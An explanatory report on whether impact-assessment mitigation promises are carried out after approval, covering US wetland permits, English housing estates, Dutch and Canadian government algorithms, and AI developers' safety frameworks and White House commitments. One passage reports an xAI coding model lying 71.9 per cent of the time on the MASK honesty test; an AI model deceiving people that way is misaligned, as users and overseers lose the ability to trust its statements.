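# Enforcing AI mitigation plans after they are written and approved

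## What mitigation plans are and where they fail after approval

A mitigation plan is a set of measures that an organisation promises to take to avoid, reduce or compensate for the harm a project or system may cause. The plan is part of a longer document that also describes the project and its risks, and an official or executive approves that document before building starts or the system goes live. United States environmental law has worked this way since 1970. Data protection law, government rules on automated decisions and the policies of AI developers now include versions of the same approach. Scrutiny is usually closest at approval, but for people who live beside the project or whose data the system handles, it matters most whether the organisation later does what it promised and whether those measures help.

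### Four kinds of document

An environmental impact statement (EIS) is a study of a project's environmental effects that the law requires before a public body approves the project. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires a federal agency to issue an EIS when its proposed action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. That action can be a permit for somebody else's project. The company that wants the permit may write the statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it. The agency asks for public comment at the outset and publishes the finished statement, which can be up to 150 pages long, excluding appendices, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. A typical mitigation measure is a promise to replant a wetland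 to replace one that a new road will cover.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is more private. European and UK law require one before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, such as large-scale monitoring of a public place. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, writes it. The UK rules (*Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*) require the controller to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list the measures against them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says in *How do we do a DPIA?* that the organisation chooses who signs off, that it must consult the ICO only if a high risk remains after mitigation, and that publication is good practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which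 brings together the EU's national regulators, similarly says in the explainer to its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026, public consultation version) that a managing director or similar official approves the assessment and that publication is optional. The ICO's list of measures includes a shorter retention period. For example, a shop might promise to delete camera footage after 30 days instead of keeping it for a year.

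An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a risk assessment of an automated decision system, usually one that a public body uses. Canada's federal departments must complete one for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The department answers 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the department must publish the results on a government website. Under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, a system at level I or II needed no special approval to operate. A level III system needed approval from the department's deputy head, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. Human review was the characteristic mitigation measure, and at levels III and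 IV a person had to make the final decision.

Finally, AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that tie particular safeguards to particular model capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under OpenAI's, for instance, a model crosses the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Approval stays inside the company. At Microsoft it falls to executive officers or their delegates, and at Cohere to the chief scientist. Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions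 had begun to write parts of it into law. Unlike the other documents, a framework is written for models that do not yet exist, and the company then has to apply it to each one as it arrives.

### The stages between a risk and a remedy

In an imaginary example, an ecologist working on an impact statement sees that a road will destroy three hectares of marsh and that replanting could replace them. The measure is now *identified*, but it counts as *promised* only once the developer commits to it. Impact assessors and enforcement officials jointly drew up a set of principles, *Environmental/Social Impact Assessment Compliance and Enforcement* (Wasserman, Schijf and colleagues, 2023), which notes that developers sometimes submit only potential measures or leave the specifics to a plan that nobody has yet written.

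Someone with authority then has to make the promise *binding*, by writing it into a permit, an order, a contract or a law, so that failing to carry it out is a breach. How and when that happens differs between the four documents. This step can also fail because the approval is vague. Wasserman and colleagues describe approval letters that leave it unclear whether the agency has approved the analysis, the project or also the proposed measures. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the professional body that published those principles, says more bluntly in its two-page summary, *Compliance and Enforcement*, that developers do not implement measures that never reach a legally binding instrument. That must be too strong as a universal rule, since some developers keep voluntary promises, but it deserves some weight as a description of what practitioners commonly see.

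Next, the measure is *carried out* when a contractor digs and plants. The EDPB's template shows which safeguards have reached this stage and which do not exist yet. The controller marks each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented, and may use "implemented" only if the safeguard operates in the live environment, "not just on paper", with evidence that it works as intended.

The measure is *effective* only if the new marsh also grows and does what the old one did. Somebody also has to keep the measure *current*. If the road authority adds two lanes ten years later, three hectares may no longer be enough, even if the marsh has grown well.

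### Having the document, doing the work, reducing the harm

Follow-through means carrying out a measure after it is approved, and effectiveness means that the measure then reduced the harm. Both are distinct from having a written plan, and any one of the three can fail without the others failing.

Suppose a shop protects its customers by deleting its camera footage after 30 days, but it never wrote the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that the law required. Its only failure is the missing document. Now suppose a hospital writes a thorough DPIA with a retention limit that would have worked, but no one schedules the deletion. In a third invented case, a benefits office assigns a person to review every automated refusal, as it promised, but the reviewer has one minute per file and confirms them all. The office has completed the paperwork and carried out its plan, but applicants are no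 better off.

The ICO's audit guidance, *Risks and data protection impact assessments (DPIA)*, warns of the hospital's failure, saying that an organisation that does not act on the results of a DPIA has not mitigated the risks. The benefits office's failure is harder to catch because an inspector needs different evidence. Morrison-Saunders, Arts and Motte (2019), writing on environmental assessment, distinguish compliance monitoring from impact monitoring and from baseline monitoring, which has to happen before the project starts. A planting invoice and a photograph can show that a developer planted a marsh. To show that the new marsh made up for the loss of the old one, someone must compare the two, and if nobody measured the old marsh in time, no later inspection can supply the missing measurements.

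Follow-through matters as well as effectiveness. A regulator can fairly require a developer to carry out its plan, such as by planting what it promised, but has a harder time assigning blame when the results also depend on things the developer doesn't control, such as the weather. Follow-through is also easier to check. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, quoted by METR, Anthropic openly chose to check follow-through, saying it would commission a roughly annual outside review to "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

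### An invented example with twenty measures

This example uses made-up numbers to show how moderate losses compound. A consultant identifies 20 measures for a new quarry. The quarry company commits to 17 and leaves three as options to consider. The agency writes 14 into the permit. The company carries out 11, of which nine work. Some years later it extends the pit, and two of the nine don't cover the places where the harm now occurs.

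| Stage | Measures left | Share kept at this step | Share of the original 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 20 | – | 100% |
| Promised | 17 | 17/20 = 85% | 85% |
| Made binding | 14 | 14/17 = 82% | 70% |
| Carried out | 11 | 11/14 = 79% | 55% |
| Effective | 9 | 9/11 = 82% | 45% |
| Kept current | 7 | 7/9 = 78% | 35% |

Each step loses less than a quarter of the measures that reach it, but together the steps leave only about 35 per cent of the original list still protecting anyone (0.85 × 0.82 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.78 ≈ 0.35). An auditor who checked only the permit conditions would report a much higher rate, 79 per cent, because the company carried out 11 of those 14. Readers therefore need to know which measures a follow-through rate is based on before they can interpret it.

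The table can also be used to estimate the effect of a single reform. If better inspections led the company to carry out all 14 binding measures, and the later loss rates stayed the same, about nine measures would survive instead of seven (14 × 9/11 × 7/9 ≈ 8.9). About five would still be lost at the later stages.

The example is too harsh in one respect, because it counts the three promises that the agency left out of the permit as failures. If the company kept them anyway, and they worked and lasted, the total would be ten, or half the list. The example also treats all the measures as equally important, which they never are in a real plan. A quarry could drop 13 trivial measures and keep the seven that matter, or do the reverse. Wasserman and colleagues advise agencies to concentrate on the most important commitments.

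### Why effort drops after approval

Before approval, a developer needs an official's signature, so it has good reason to offer mitigation measures, and an official who doubts them can hold up the project by refusing to sign. After approval, the developer has its permit, and each remaining measure is mostly an expense. An official who wants a promised marsh planted must then act against a project that already employs people and has loans to repay. Wasserman and colleagues describe strong economic pressure on developers to start work as soon as they have the site, the financing and the design. They add that where a place needs the investment, officials may enforce unevenly or set penalties too low to change behaviour.

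In some systems, the approving agency is no longer responsible for compliance once the developer has built the project. Wasserman and colleagues also remark that staff in assessment offices don't look for developments that skipped assessment because they have "more than enough work to do with the projects before them". The same workload must also discourage return visits to a finished quarry. The authorities that take over later often prefer not to spend time on a project while its details are unsettled, so they inherit promises they didn't help draft. Much of the checking then falls to the developer because, as Morrison-Saunders points out in *Exploring the dimensions of EIA Follow-up*, regulators often expect the party that runs the project to do most of the follow-up.

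Professional habit also keeps attention on the document. Frost, in an older chapter on the monitoring and auditing of environmental assessments, complains that a preoccupation with producing good statements has drawn attention away from what happens on the ground. Lawsuits reinforce the habit in the United States. Karkkainen writes in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that agencies that fear a legal challenge to a statement's adequacy often substitute quantity for quality, producing a large, costly and uninformative document. Congress has since given agencies two years to complete a statement, in the same part of the U.S. Code as the page limits, and a project sponsor can go to court if the agency misses the deadline. Those rules may well produce shorter and faster statements, but they apply to the period before approval.

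An organization can benefit from promising mitigation measures before it implements them. The IAIA warns that developers may escape more rigorous review by offering measures and then failing to implement them. Canada's questionnaire allows a milder version of this. A department that collects at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points gets 15 per cent off its raw risk score. A hypothetical system with 90 of the 169 possible risk points scores 53 per cent, which puts it on level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and moves it to level II, where the requirements are lighter. At the design stage, many of the answers can only describe intentions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat therefore tells departments to complete the questionnaire again before launch, to confirm that the results match the system they built. How well this works depends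 on how candidly the department answers the second time.

With DPIAs and safety frameworks, the applicant and the approver belong to the same organisation, so the approver does not move on to another applicant and can ask about progress at any time. Under the ICO's guidance, a data protection officer, the organisation's in-house adviser on data law, must monitor how well the organisation has implemented its planned measures. But the executive who signs usually wants the launch as much as the team that asked for it, so the executive may have had little leverage over the team even before approval.

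One remedy is to approve processing on conditions that the controller must meet before it starts, as the EDPB's template allows. This suits encryption or staff training, which an organisation can finish in advance. It does much less for a retention limit or a human reviewer, because deletion and review can only happen once the system is running.

Reputation, however, gives companies a reason to keep their commitments. The IAIA observes that broken promises erode public confidence and put the acceptance of future projects at risk. Provided that outsiders find out, this matters more to a company that expects to apply again next year than to one set up to build a single dam.

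### Buildings and models

An AI model is much easier to change after approval than a bridge. Environmental regulators do have to deal with approved projects that change, as traffic grows or owners make alterations, but a bridge five years after approval is still largely the one the agency assessed. An AI developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or replace it with a new version under the same product name. A safeguard that was adequate in spring may therefore be inadequate by autumn, even if the developer has kept all its commitments.

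The rules for software partly allow for this. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that significantly modifies an automated system needs an updated AIA and may have to add measures. Among the AI developers whose policies METR compares, Google DeepMind promises a further risk assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, but the company decides what counts as meaningful. Microsoft promises to repeat its initial capability check at least every six months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable after its original training.

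## How much of what is promised gets done

Few people return to a site with the approved plan to count how many of the promised measures the developer carried out. Morgan and Hough (2015) found that such evaluations had become rarer in American wetland regulation over the previous 15 years. Most environmental studies start with measures already in a permit, so they miss any that were dropped earlier. The studies also differ in what they count as done, since some researchers checked the site for trees and others checked paperwork.

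### Wildlife features on English housing estates

A council in England that gives a company permission to build houses can require it to add features for wildlife, such as native hedges or bat boxes. *Lost Nature* (Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite, 2024) checked for such features on 42 finished estates in five council areas. Each estate had between 10 and 500 houses and was first approved between 2012 and 2020. The researchers, from the universities of Sheffield and Oxford and Leicestershire County Council, collected the planting plans, ecological schemes and upkeep instructions for each estate. In the summer of 2024 they walked every street and public space, examined each tree and checked each house for boxes. Two people visited 38 of the 42 sites.

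The surveyors counted a feature as done if it was present and in reasonable condition. A healthy tree scored one, a sickly tree a half, and a dead or missing tree zero. If a plan showed three areas of scrub and the surveyors found two, the estate scored two out of three, whatever the size of the areas. They accepted a different native tree species from the one planned as long as the overall mix roughly matched the plan.

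By this count, 53 per cent of the promised features were in place. The rate was 71 per cent for ponds, 61 per cent for trees, 41 per cent for wildflower grassland, and about 25 per cent for both bat boxes and bird boxes. The team found signs of hedgehog gaps in the fences on only two of the 12 estates that should have had them, and found none of the 12 promised insect boxes.

The headline figure depends heavily on trees, which make up 4,654 of the roughly 6,280 items on the plans. Without them the rate falls to 34 per cent. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure reflects how much each feature matters to wildlife. A street tree, a whole meadow and a strip of woodland-edge planting each count as one item. Developers had sown only six of the 33 woodland-edge seed strips that the plans called for, which in the worst cases left ancient woodland without the buffer that planners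 had required.

The sample is also limited, because the team chose councils that put full planning records online and left out estates whose plans contained no wildlife features. Chapman and colleagues expect the same pattern elsewhere because the results barely differed between the five councils. That is reasonable, but five councils is a small sample for England. Wild Justice, a campaign group that takes legal cases on behalf of nature, commissioned the work. Counting item by item leaves less room for a sponsor's views than a general verdict would, though the surveyors still had to use judgement. A meadow that a contractor mows every fortnight soon looks like one that nobody sowed, so the surveyors could not always tell whether the builder or the contractor was at fault.

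### Wetlands on paper and on the ground

Anyone who wants to fill in a wetland in the United States generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which can require the permit holder to create or restore another wetland in return. In *Wetlands Protection* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Corps tracks these replacements. GAO read 152 files on permits issued in fiscal year 2000, from seven of the Corps' 38 districts. The Corps had required monitoring reports in 89 of those cases, but only 21 of the 89 files (24 per cent) contained one. Only 15 per cent of the 152 files showed that the Corps had inspected the site.

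The 24 per cent comes from GAO's count of documents in files, so it does not measure the share of wetlands that permit holders replaced. A company may have successfully restored a marsh without writing to the Corps about it, or the Corps may have lost the letter. GAO concluded that the districts could not say for certain whether the required work had been done on thousands of acres. The files were fuller for mitigation banks, which are businesses that restore wetlands and sell the credit to permit holders. Of the 60 banks that had to send reports, 70 per cent had sent at least one.

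GAO returned to the subject two decades later in *Clean Water Act* (2026), which covers 85 files from three districts. Every bank in those files with at least a year of active monitoring had filed a report, and inspections were more common than before. The improvement was uneven. Officials in Jacksonville, Florida, said that permit holders send them hundreds of reports a year and that they do not have the staff to confirm that every report has arrived. GAO warns that its findings do not generalize to other districts. The closest figure to a measure of performance comes from officials in St. Paul, Minnesota, who said that about 75 per cent of the actively monitored banks and similar sites in their district were mostly or fully compliant. The district produced that figure itself, and "mostly" compliant could include a wide range of shortfalls.

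The Corps has had similar trouble accounting for the mitigation it owes on its own construction projects. GAO found that the Corps' reports to Congress on that work had been inconsistent or incomplete for 12 years (Cusick, 2024, *Army Corps fails to sufficiently report on mitigation, GAO says*).

Ambrose, Callaway and Lee (2007), in *An Evaluation of Compensatory Mitigation Projects*, studied wetland projects in California. They assessed 143 files drawn at random from the state's database of permits issued between 1991 and 2002, and visited the projects behind 129 of them. They scored the permit holder's compliance with each condition from zero, for no attempt, to 100 per cent, for meeting it in full.

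The average score was 84 per cent, and the permit holders delivered 417 of the 445 acres they owed. But they met every condition in only 46 per cent of the files, and in only 16 per cent when the researchers used the more detailed mitigation plans as the test. Permit holders averaged 99 per cent on conditions that involved a third party, such as paying into a mitigation bank, but 59 per cent on monitoring and sending in reports. The low score for reporting is another reason to treat GAO's 24 per cent as a measure of paperwork.

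Ambrose and colleagues then assessed the condition of the new wetlands with a rapid field method that scores a site's surroundings, water, physical structure and plant life. They set their grades by applying the same method to 47 reference wetlands around the state. Only 19 per cent of the files had resulted in wetlands in optimal condition. Just over half had resulted in sub-optimal wetlands, and about a quarter in marginal or poor ones.

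Compliance was only a weak predictor of wetland condition. A straight-line relationship with compliance scores accounted for about an eighth of the variation in condition scores (r² = 0.126), and delivering the full acreage accounted for almost none of it (r² = 0.015).

Ambrose and colleagues mainly blame the permits. Regulators had written conditions about vegetation and paid too little attention to how water moves through a site, so a company could meet every condition and still end up with a poor marsh. The California State Water Resources Control Board, which had commissioned the study, accepted that some of the replacement wetlands were in poor biological health and said it was considering new rules.

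The 84 per cent figure is probably too high. The team searched for 429 files and found only 257, and the agencies probably did not monitor the projects whose files they had lost more closely than the others. The team also excluded 13 of the files it found because of possible compliance problems, such as a company that had damaged a wetland and replaced none of it. It left many conditions unscored for lack of evidence.

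The 19 per cent also needs care because nobody had measured the original wetlands before the builders filled them in, and some of those may have been in poor condition too. Ambrose and colleagues think the state probably lost wetland function overall, but they say their study cannot settle the matter. A smaller survey by the California Water Boards was more encouraging. It found that most projects around San Francisco Bay with permits at least five years old complied with their conditions and were providing the intended habitat. That is an easier test than a comparison with reference wetlands, which may explain part of the difference.

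### Algorithms in Dutch and Canadian government

Auditors of government software have mostly asked the more basic question of whether an agency has assessed the risks and put ordinary controls in place. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that three algorithms passed on every point, including one that decides whether a driver is medically fit to hold a licence. A police system that forecasts where crime is likely failed, and the police had not checked it for bias. The national identity office could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

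These results are weaker evidence of broken promises than they may seem. The court drew up the requirements itself in 2021 because the government had none, so the agencies had never formally adopted the standard they failed. The court also chose the nine algorithms after a risk analysis (Netherlands Court of Audit, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022), so three out of nine is a poor guide to the rest of the government's algorithms. After the audit, the minister responsible for digital policy promised immediate action, but the court worried about follow-through. It found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to be at odds with the minister's intentions.

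Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) ran a broader survey. It asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years, and they listed 433. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) gives the results: the organisations reported a risk assessment for 46 per cent of the systems and no assessment for 28 per cent, and for the other 26 per cent the answer was unknown. The court's English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), combines the last two groups and says that organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems. The Dutch text is more careful in places, referring to systems with no *demonstrable* assessment.

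Only 120 of the 433 systems were in use. Most of the others were experiments or had already ended, and a team might be excused for not fully assessing the risks of a prototype it soon abandoned. The missing assessments are harder to excuse for the 30 systems that the organisations themselves called high-risk, a third of which had none.

The organisations supplied all of these answers, and the court did not check them. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out that an organisation has an incentive to classify a system as minimal risk because it then has fewer requirements to meet. Some of the risk labels were also provisional. In a presentation of the results, Van Noordt (2024) quotes one organisation that had sorted its systems by rough type and expected to move some of them when it did "the actual classification". The true number of high-risk systems could well be above 30.

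Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the government's public Algorithm Register, though many did not have to be, and the deadline for systems with a large impact on the public was more than a year away. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet conceded that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025), a summary of the cabinet's letter to parliament.

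Canada has required algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) since April 2019. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports that departments had published 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Officials at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told Kaye that the quality had improved over those five years, partly because departments had begun to involve lawyers and subject specialists as well as computer staff. A completion rate cannot be calculated from the published AIAs, because they do not show how many systems should have had one but did not. Determining how many were on time would also require the date each system went live.

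### Data protection impact assessments

The evidence on DPIAs is thinner still, because most organisations keep theirs private. An outsider can't check whether a hospital deleted data by the dates promised in its DPIA, as Chapman and colleagues checked planting plans on site. A regulator that asks organisations whether they have written a DPIA learns only how many have one. The Dutch audits occasionally report on individual cases. In 2022, for instance, the court found that the identity office had not assessed what its passport-photograph software meant for data protection. Occasional cases like this can't be used to calculate a rate, and there is no figure for DPIAs comparable to the 53 per cent for English housing estates.

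### AI companies and the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The eight commitments include having people attack the companies' models in search of dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting on what models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

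The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could have scored 48 points in total. The five companies that scored above zero got no more than two points each, so the total was at most ten points, or 20.8 per cent.

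A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have some reason to keep their security arrangements private. Some signatories also do little model development, so the commitment on weights was not well suited to them.

The scoring could be generous too. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no image or audio models. All 16 got a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by a government institute. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual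 exploitation.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories, most of which belong to the forum, already had practices closer to the commitments. It seems just as likely that large developers publish more about everything they do. The study didn't measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so it can't show whether the commitments changed their behaviour.

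### Missed deadlines and late reports

Outsiders can check a promise more easily if it includes a date or a number. The Midas Project, a campaign group, tracks how AI companies treat their own safety policies, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's cases.

The clearest case is xAI, which agreed at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to adopt a safety framework. In February 2025 it published a draft that was mostly placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline the company had set itself. Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay.

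The August version set an unusually definite rule, under which xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of model honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it can only talk. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just within the limit.

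The case against Google involves more inference and rests on the company's promise to reassess models that improve materially. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

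A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that the public had therefore used it for a week without a model card. The jump in the score makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. If Google did run the further evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to test the model and only been late in reporting the results.

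Gallagher also criticises OpenAI over its GPT-5.3-Codex model, though that dispute depends on the wording of OpenAI's framework. These cases show that developers sometimes miss their own deadlines and release models that appear to break their own rules. They are not enough to estimate how often this happens, because the Midas Project looks for violations and does not count the deadlines that companies meet.

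### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The figure is 53 per cent for both the builders of English housing estates and the AI companies, but this is a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things. Chapman and colleagues looked for the trees themselves, while Wang and colleagues looked for public statements. By the second method, a builder that planted every tree but published nothing would have scored zero, and one with a detailed web page might have scored quite well without planting any. New York City's hiring-tool law raises a similar difficulty, because an employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law or may not be covered by it.

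The studies also divide by different things.

| Source | Unit | Counts as done when | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and colleagues | A promised feature, with each tree counted separately | A surveyor finds it in place | 53% |
| GAO, 2005 | A permit file that should hold a monitoring report | The file holds one | 24% |
| Ambrose and colleagues | A permit file | The holder met every condition in full | 46% |
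| Ambrose and colleagues | A permit file with a site to visit | The wetland is in optimal condition | 19% |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022 | An algorithm chosen after a risk analysis | It meets every requirement on the court's list | 33% |
| Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024 | An AI system, in use or not | The organisation reports a risk assessment | 46% |
| Wang and colleagues | One indicator for one company | The company has published enough evidence | 53% |

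The choice of unit can affect a compliance rate more than the conduct being measured. Counting only those who meet every condition gives a lower figure than averaging across conditions, so the same California permit holders can score 46 per cent on the first measure and 84 per cent on the second. A long list of easy items raises the rate, as the trees did in England. Some units in the table are not promises. The Dutch organisations had not necessarily promised to assess each of their experiments, so the 54 per cent without a demonstrable assessment is not a rate of broken promises.

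Comparisons within a single study are safer. Chapman and colleagues used the same surveyors on the same estates for ponds and bat boxes, so the gap between 71 and 25 per cent probably reflects what the builders and their contractors did.

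## When a promised measure becomes a legal duty

Ambrose and colleagues could score California's permit holders condition by condition because regulators had written the wetland measures into permits. This made the measures binding, so failing to carry one out was a breach. Many promised measures never become permit conditions and stay in the assessment, where they may be predictions, suggestions or plans that depend on somebody else's budget. The law governing the assessment then determines whether anyone has to carry them out.

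### A ski resort in a national forest

The leading case in United States federal law is the Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). In 1978 a company, Methow Recreation, applied for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. In its environmental impact statement (EIS), the Forest Service expected the most serious effects to come from the building that the resort would attract to the valley below. Wood stoves there would foul the air in still weather, and new houses would take winter range from the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15 per cent, while the state's game department thought it could shrink by more than half.

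The statement listed measures the Forest Service could take on the mountain, such as keeping new roads away from fawning cover and restricting traffic on some roads in June. In the valley, most of the measures were up to the county, such as rezoning the deer's winter range and limiting the number of wood stoves. The Forest Service described all these measures as conceptual and left the details to later stages of planning. When it decided in 1984 to issue a permit, four organisations appealed within the agency, lost and went to court. A federal appeals court agreed with them that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the agency to mitigate the harm, and therefore to develop the necessary measures before it granted the permit.

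The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Stevens accepted that an EIS must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail. NEPA requires agencies to report unavoidable harm, and they can't identify it without considering what harm they could avoid. Readers also need the discussion to judge how serious an effect is, because harm that can be fixed at trivial expense is less serious than harm that even vast spending would only reduce.

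In his view the duty ended there. Congress had chosen to influence agencies by making them study and publish the consequences of their actions, without telling them what to decide. NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd. Requiring a finished mitigation plan before the agency could act would have turned a law about procedure into one about results. It would also have let the county delay a federal decision, since only the county and the state could take most of the valley measures.

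After finishing the statement, the Forest Service signed a memorandum with the county, a state department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency in which various parties committed to mitigation. The appeals court saw no assurance that anyone would carry it out. The Supreme Court answered that an agency with no duty to mitigate has no duty to obtain such assurances.

The permit's binding conditions covered the company's own work. The Forest Service would not treat a stage of construction as complete until it had accepted the replanting, and the company had to fit spark screens to open fireplaces. Leaving out a spark screen would therefore have breached the permit, but the loss of the deer's winter range would not have violated NEPA. Other laws can require wildlife protection, and the Court mentioned the Endangered Species Act, but the Forest Service expected no harm to endangered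 species at Sandy Butte.

The Court expected publicity to achieve some of what a legal duty would. It reasoned that a published statement puts pressure on the agency and warns local governments in time for them to act. That is plausible before approval, when objectors can still change the result, but less so once the company has its permit and public attention has moved on.

### Measures that an agency adopts in its decision

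Federal regulations used to give some promises more force. Under rules issued in 1978 by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office that advises on NEPA, an agency that had finished an EIS had to publish a record of decision identifying the mitigation measures it was adopting. Section 1505.3 required the agency to carry out those measures and to include appropriate conditions in its permits and grants. Measures discussed in the EIS but left out of the decision stayed optional. The duty fell on the agency, and a company had to do only what the agency required of it in a permit, grant or contract.

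CEQ's *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011) advised agencies to promise only mitigation measures that they had the legal authority to perform and could expect to pay for. It also advised them to make permits and funding conditional on those measures, then monitor whether the measures were carried out and whether they worked. If the money might run out during the life of the project, the agency was to disclose that and assess the environmental effects. A footnote stated that the guidance was not legally enforceable.

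Much of the guidance concerns a legal way for agencies to avoid writing an environmental impact statement (EIS). An agency that is unsure whether a project's effects would be significant can first write a shorter environmental assessment. If it finds that the effects would not be significant, it does not need an EIS. Sometimes that finding depends on mitigation the agency promises, and officials then call it a mitigated finding of no significant impact. For example, a road might destroy enough marsh to require an EIS, but the agency promises to replace the marsh and so writes only the assessment. If nobody replaces the marsh, the agency has avoided the EIS on a false premise.

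In its *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011), CEQ accepted that failed mitigation calls such a finding into question, but it did not require the agency to start again. CEQ said the agency should consider a further assessment if it still had a decision to make about the project. Once the road was open and no federal decision remained, the agency could enforce any conditions in its permits, but otherwise it could only apply the lessons to later projects.

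The Army had gone further by requiring, in its own NEPA regulation, that whoever proposed a project carry out the measures named in the decision. CEQ presented the regulation to other agencies as an example of a binding commitment.

### What remains after the regulations

An interim rule removed the 1978 regulations and their later versions in April 2025, and CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the change final in January 2026. CEQ reasoned that its power to bind other agencies had come from President Carter's 1977 order, which President Trump had revoked. The general federal duty to carry out adopted measures ended with the regulations, because NEPA itself had never contained it. The 2011 guidance lost most of its legal support too, since its mandatory passages only described what the statute and the regulations required.

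*Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), a memorandum from CEQ's chairman, advised agencies to consider voluntarily relying on the old regulations for reviews already under way. Agencies might prefer to put their new procedures in a handbook rather than a codified regulation because a handbook can be changed more quickly. Many had already done so. *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* (Martin and Perls, 2025) reported that the departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior were replacing large parts of their regulations with procedures that the departments themselves said lacked the force of law. The Energy Department reserved the right to depart from its procedures case by case. In July 2025 the Army also issued an interim rule on the regulation that CEQ had once recommended to others.

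Agencies can still bind a developer by writing a measure into a permit, lease, grant or contract under their other legal powers. Wetland replacement, for example, comes under a 2008 rule that the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency issued under the Clean Water Act, so it does not depend on CEQ's regulations. A promise that appears only in the agency's own decision has less legal backing than it did in 2024, so an official who wants a measure to happen now has more reason to put it in the permit.

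### Should courts enforce the promises in a statement?

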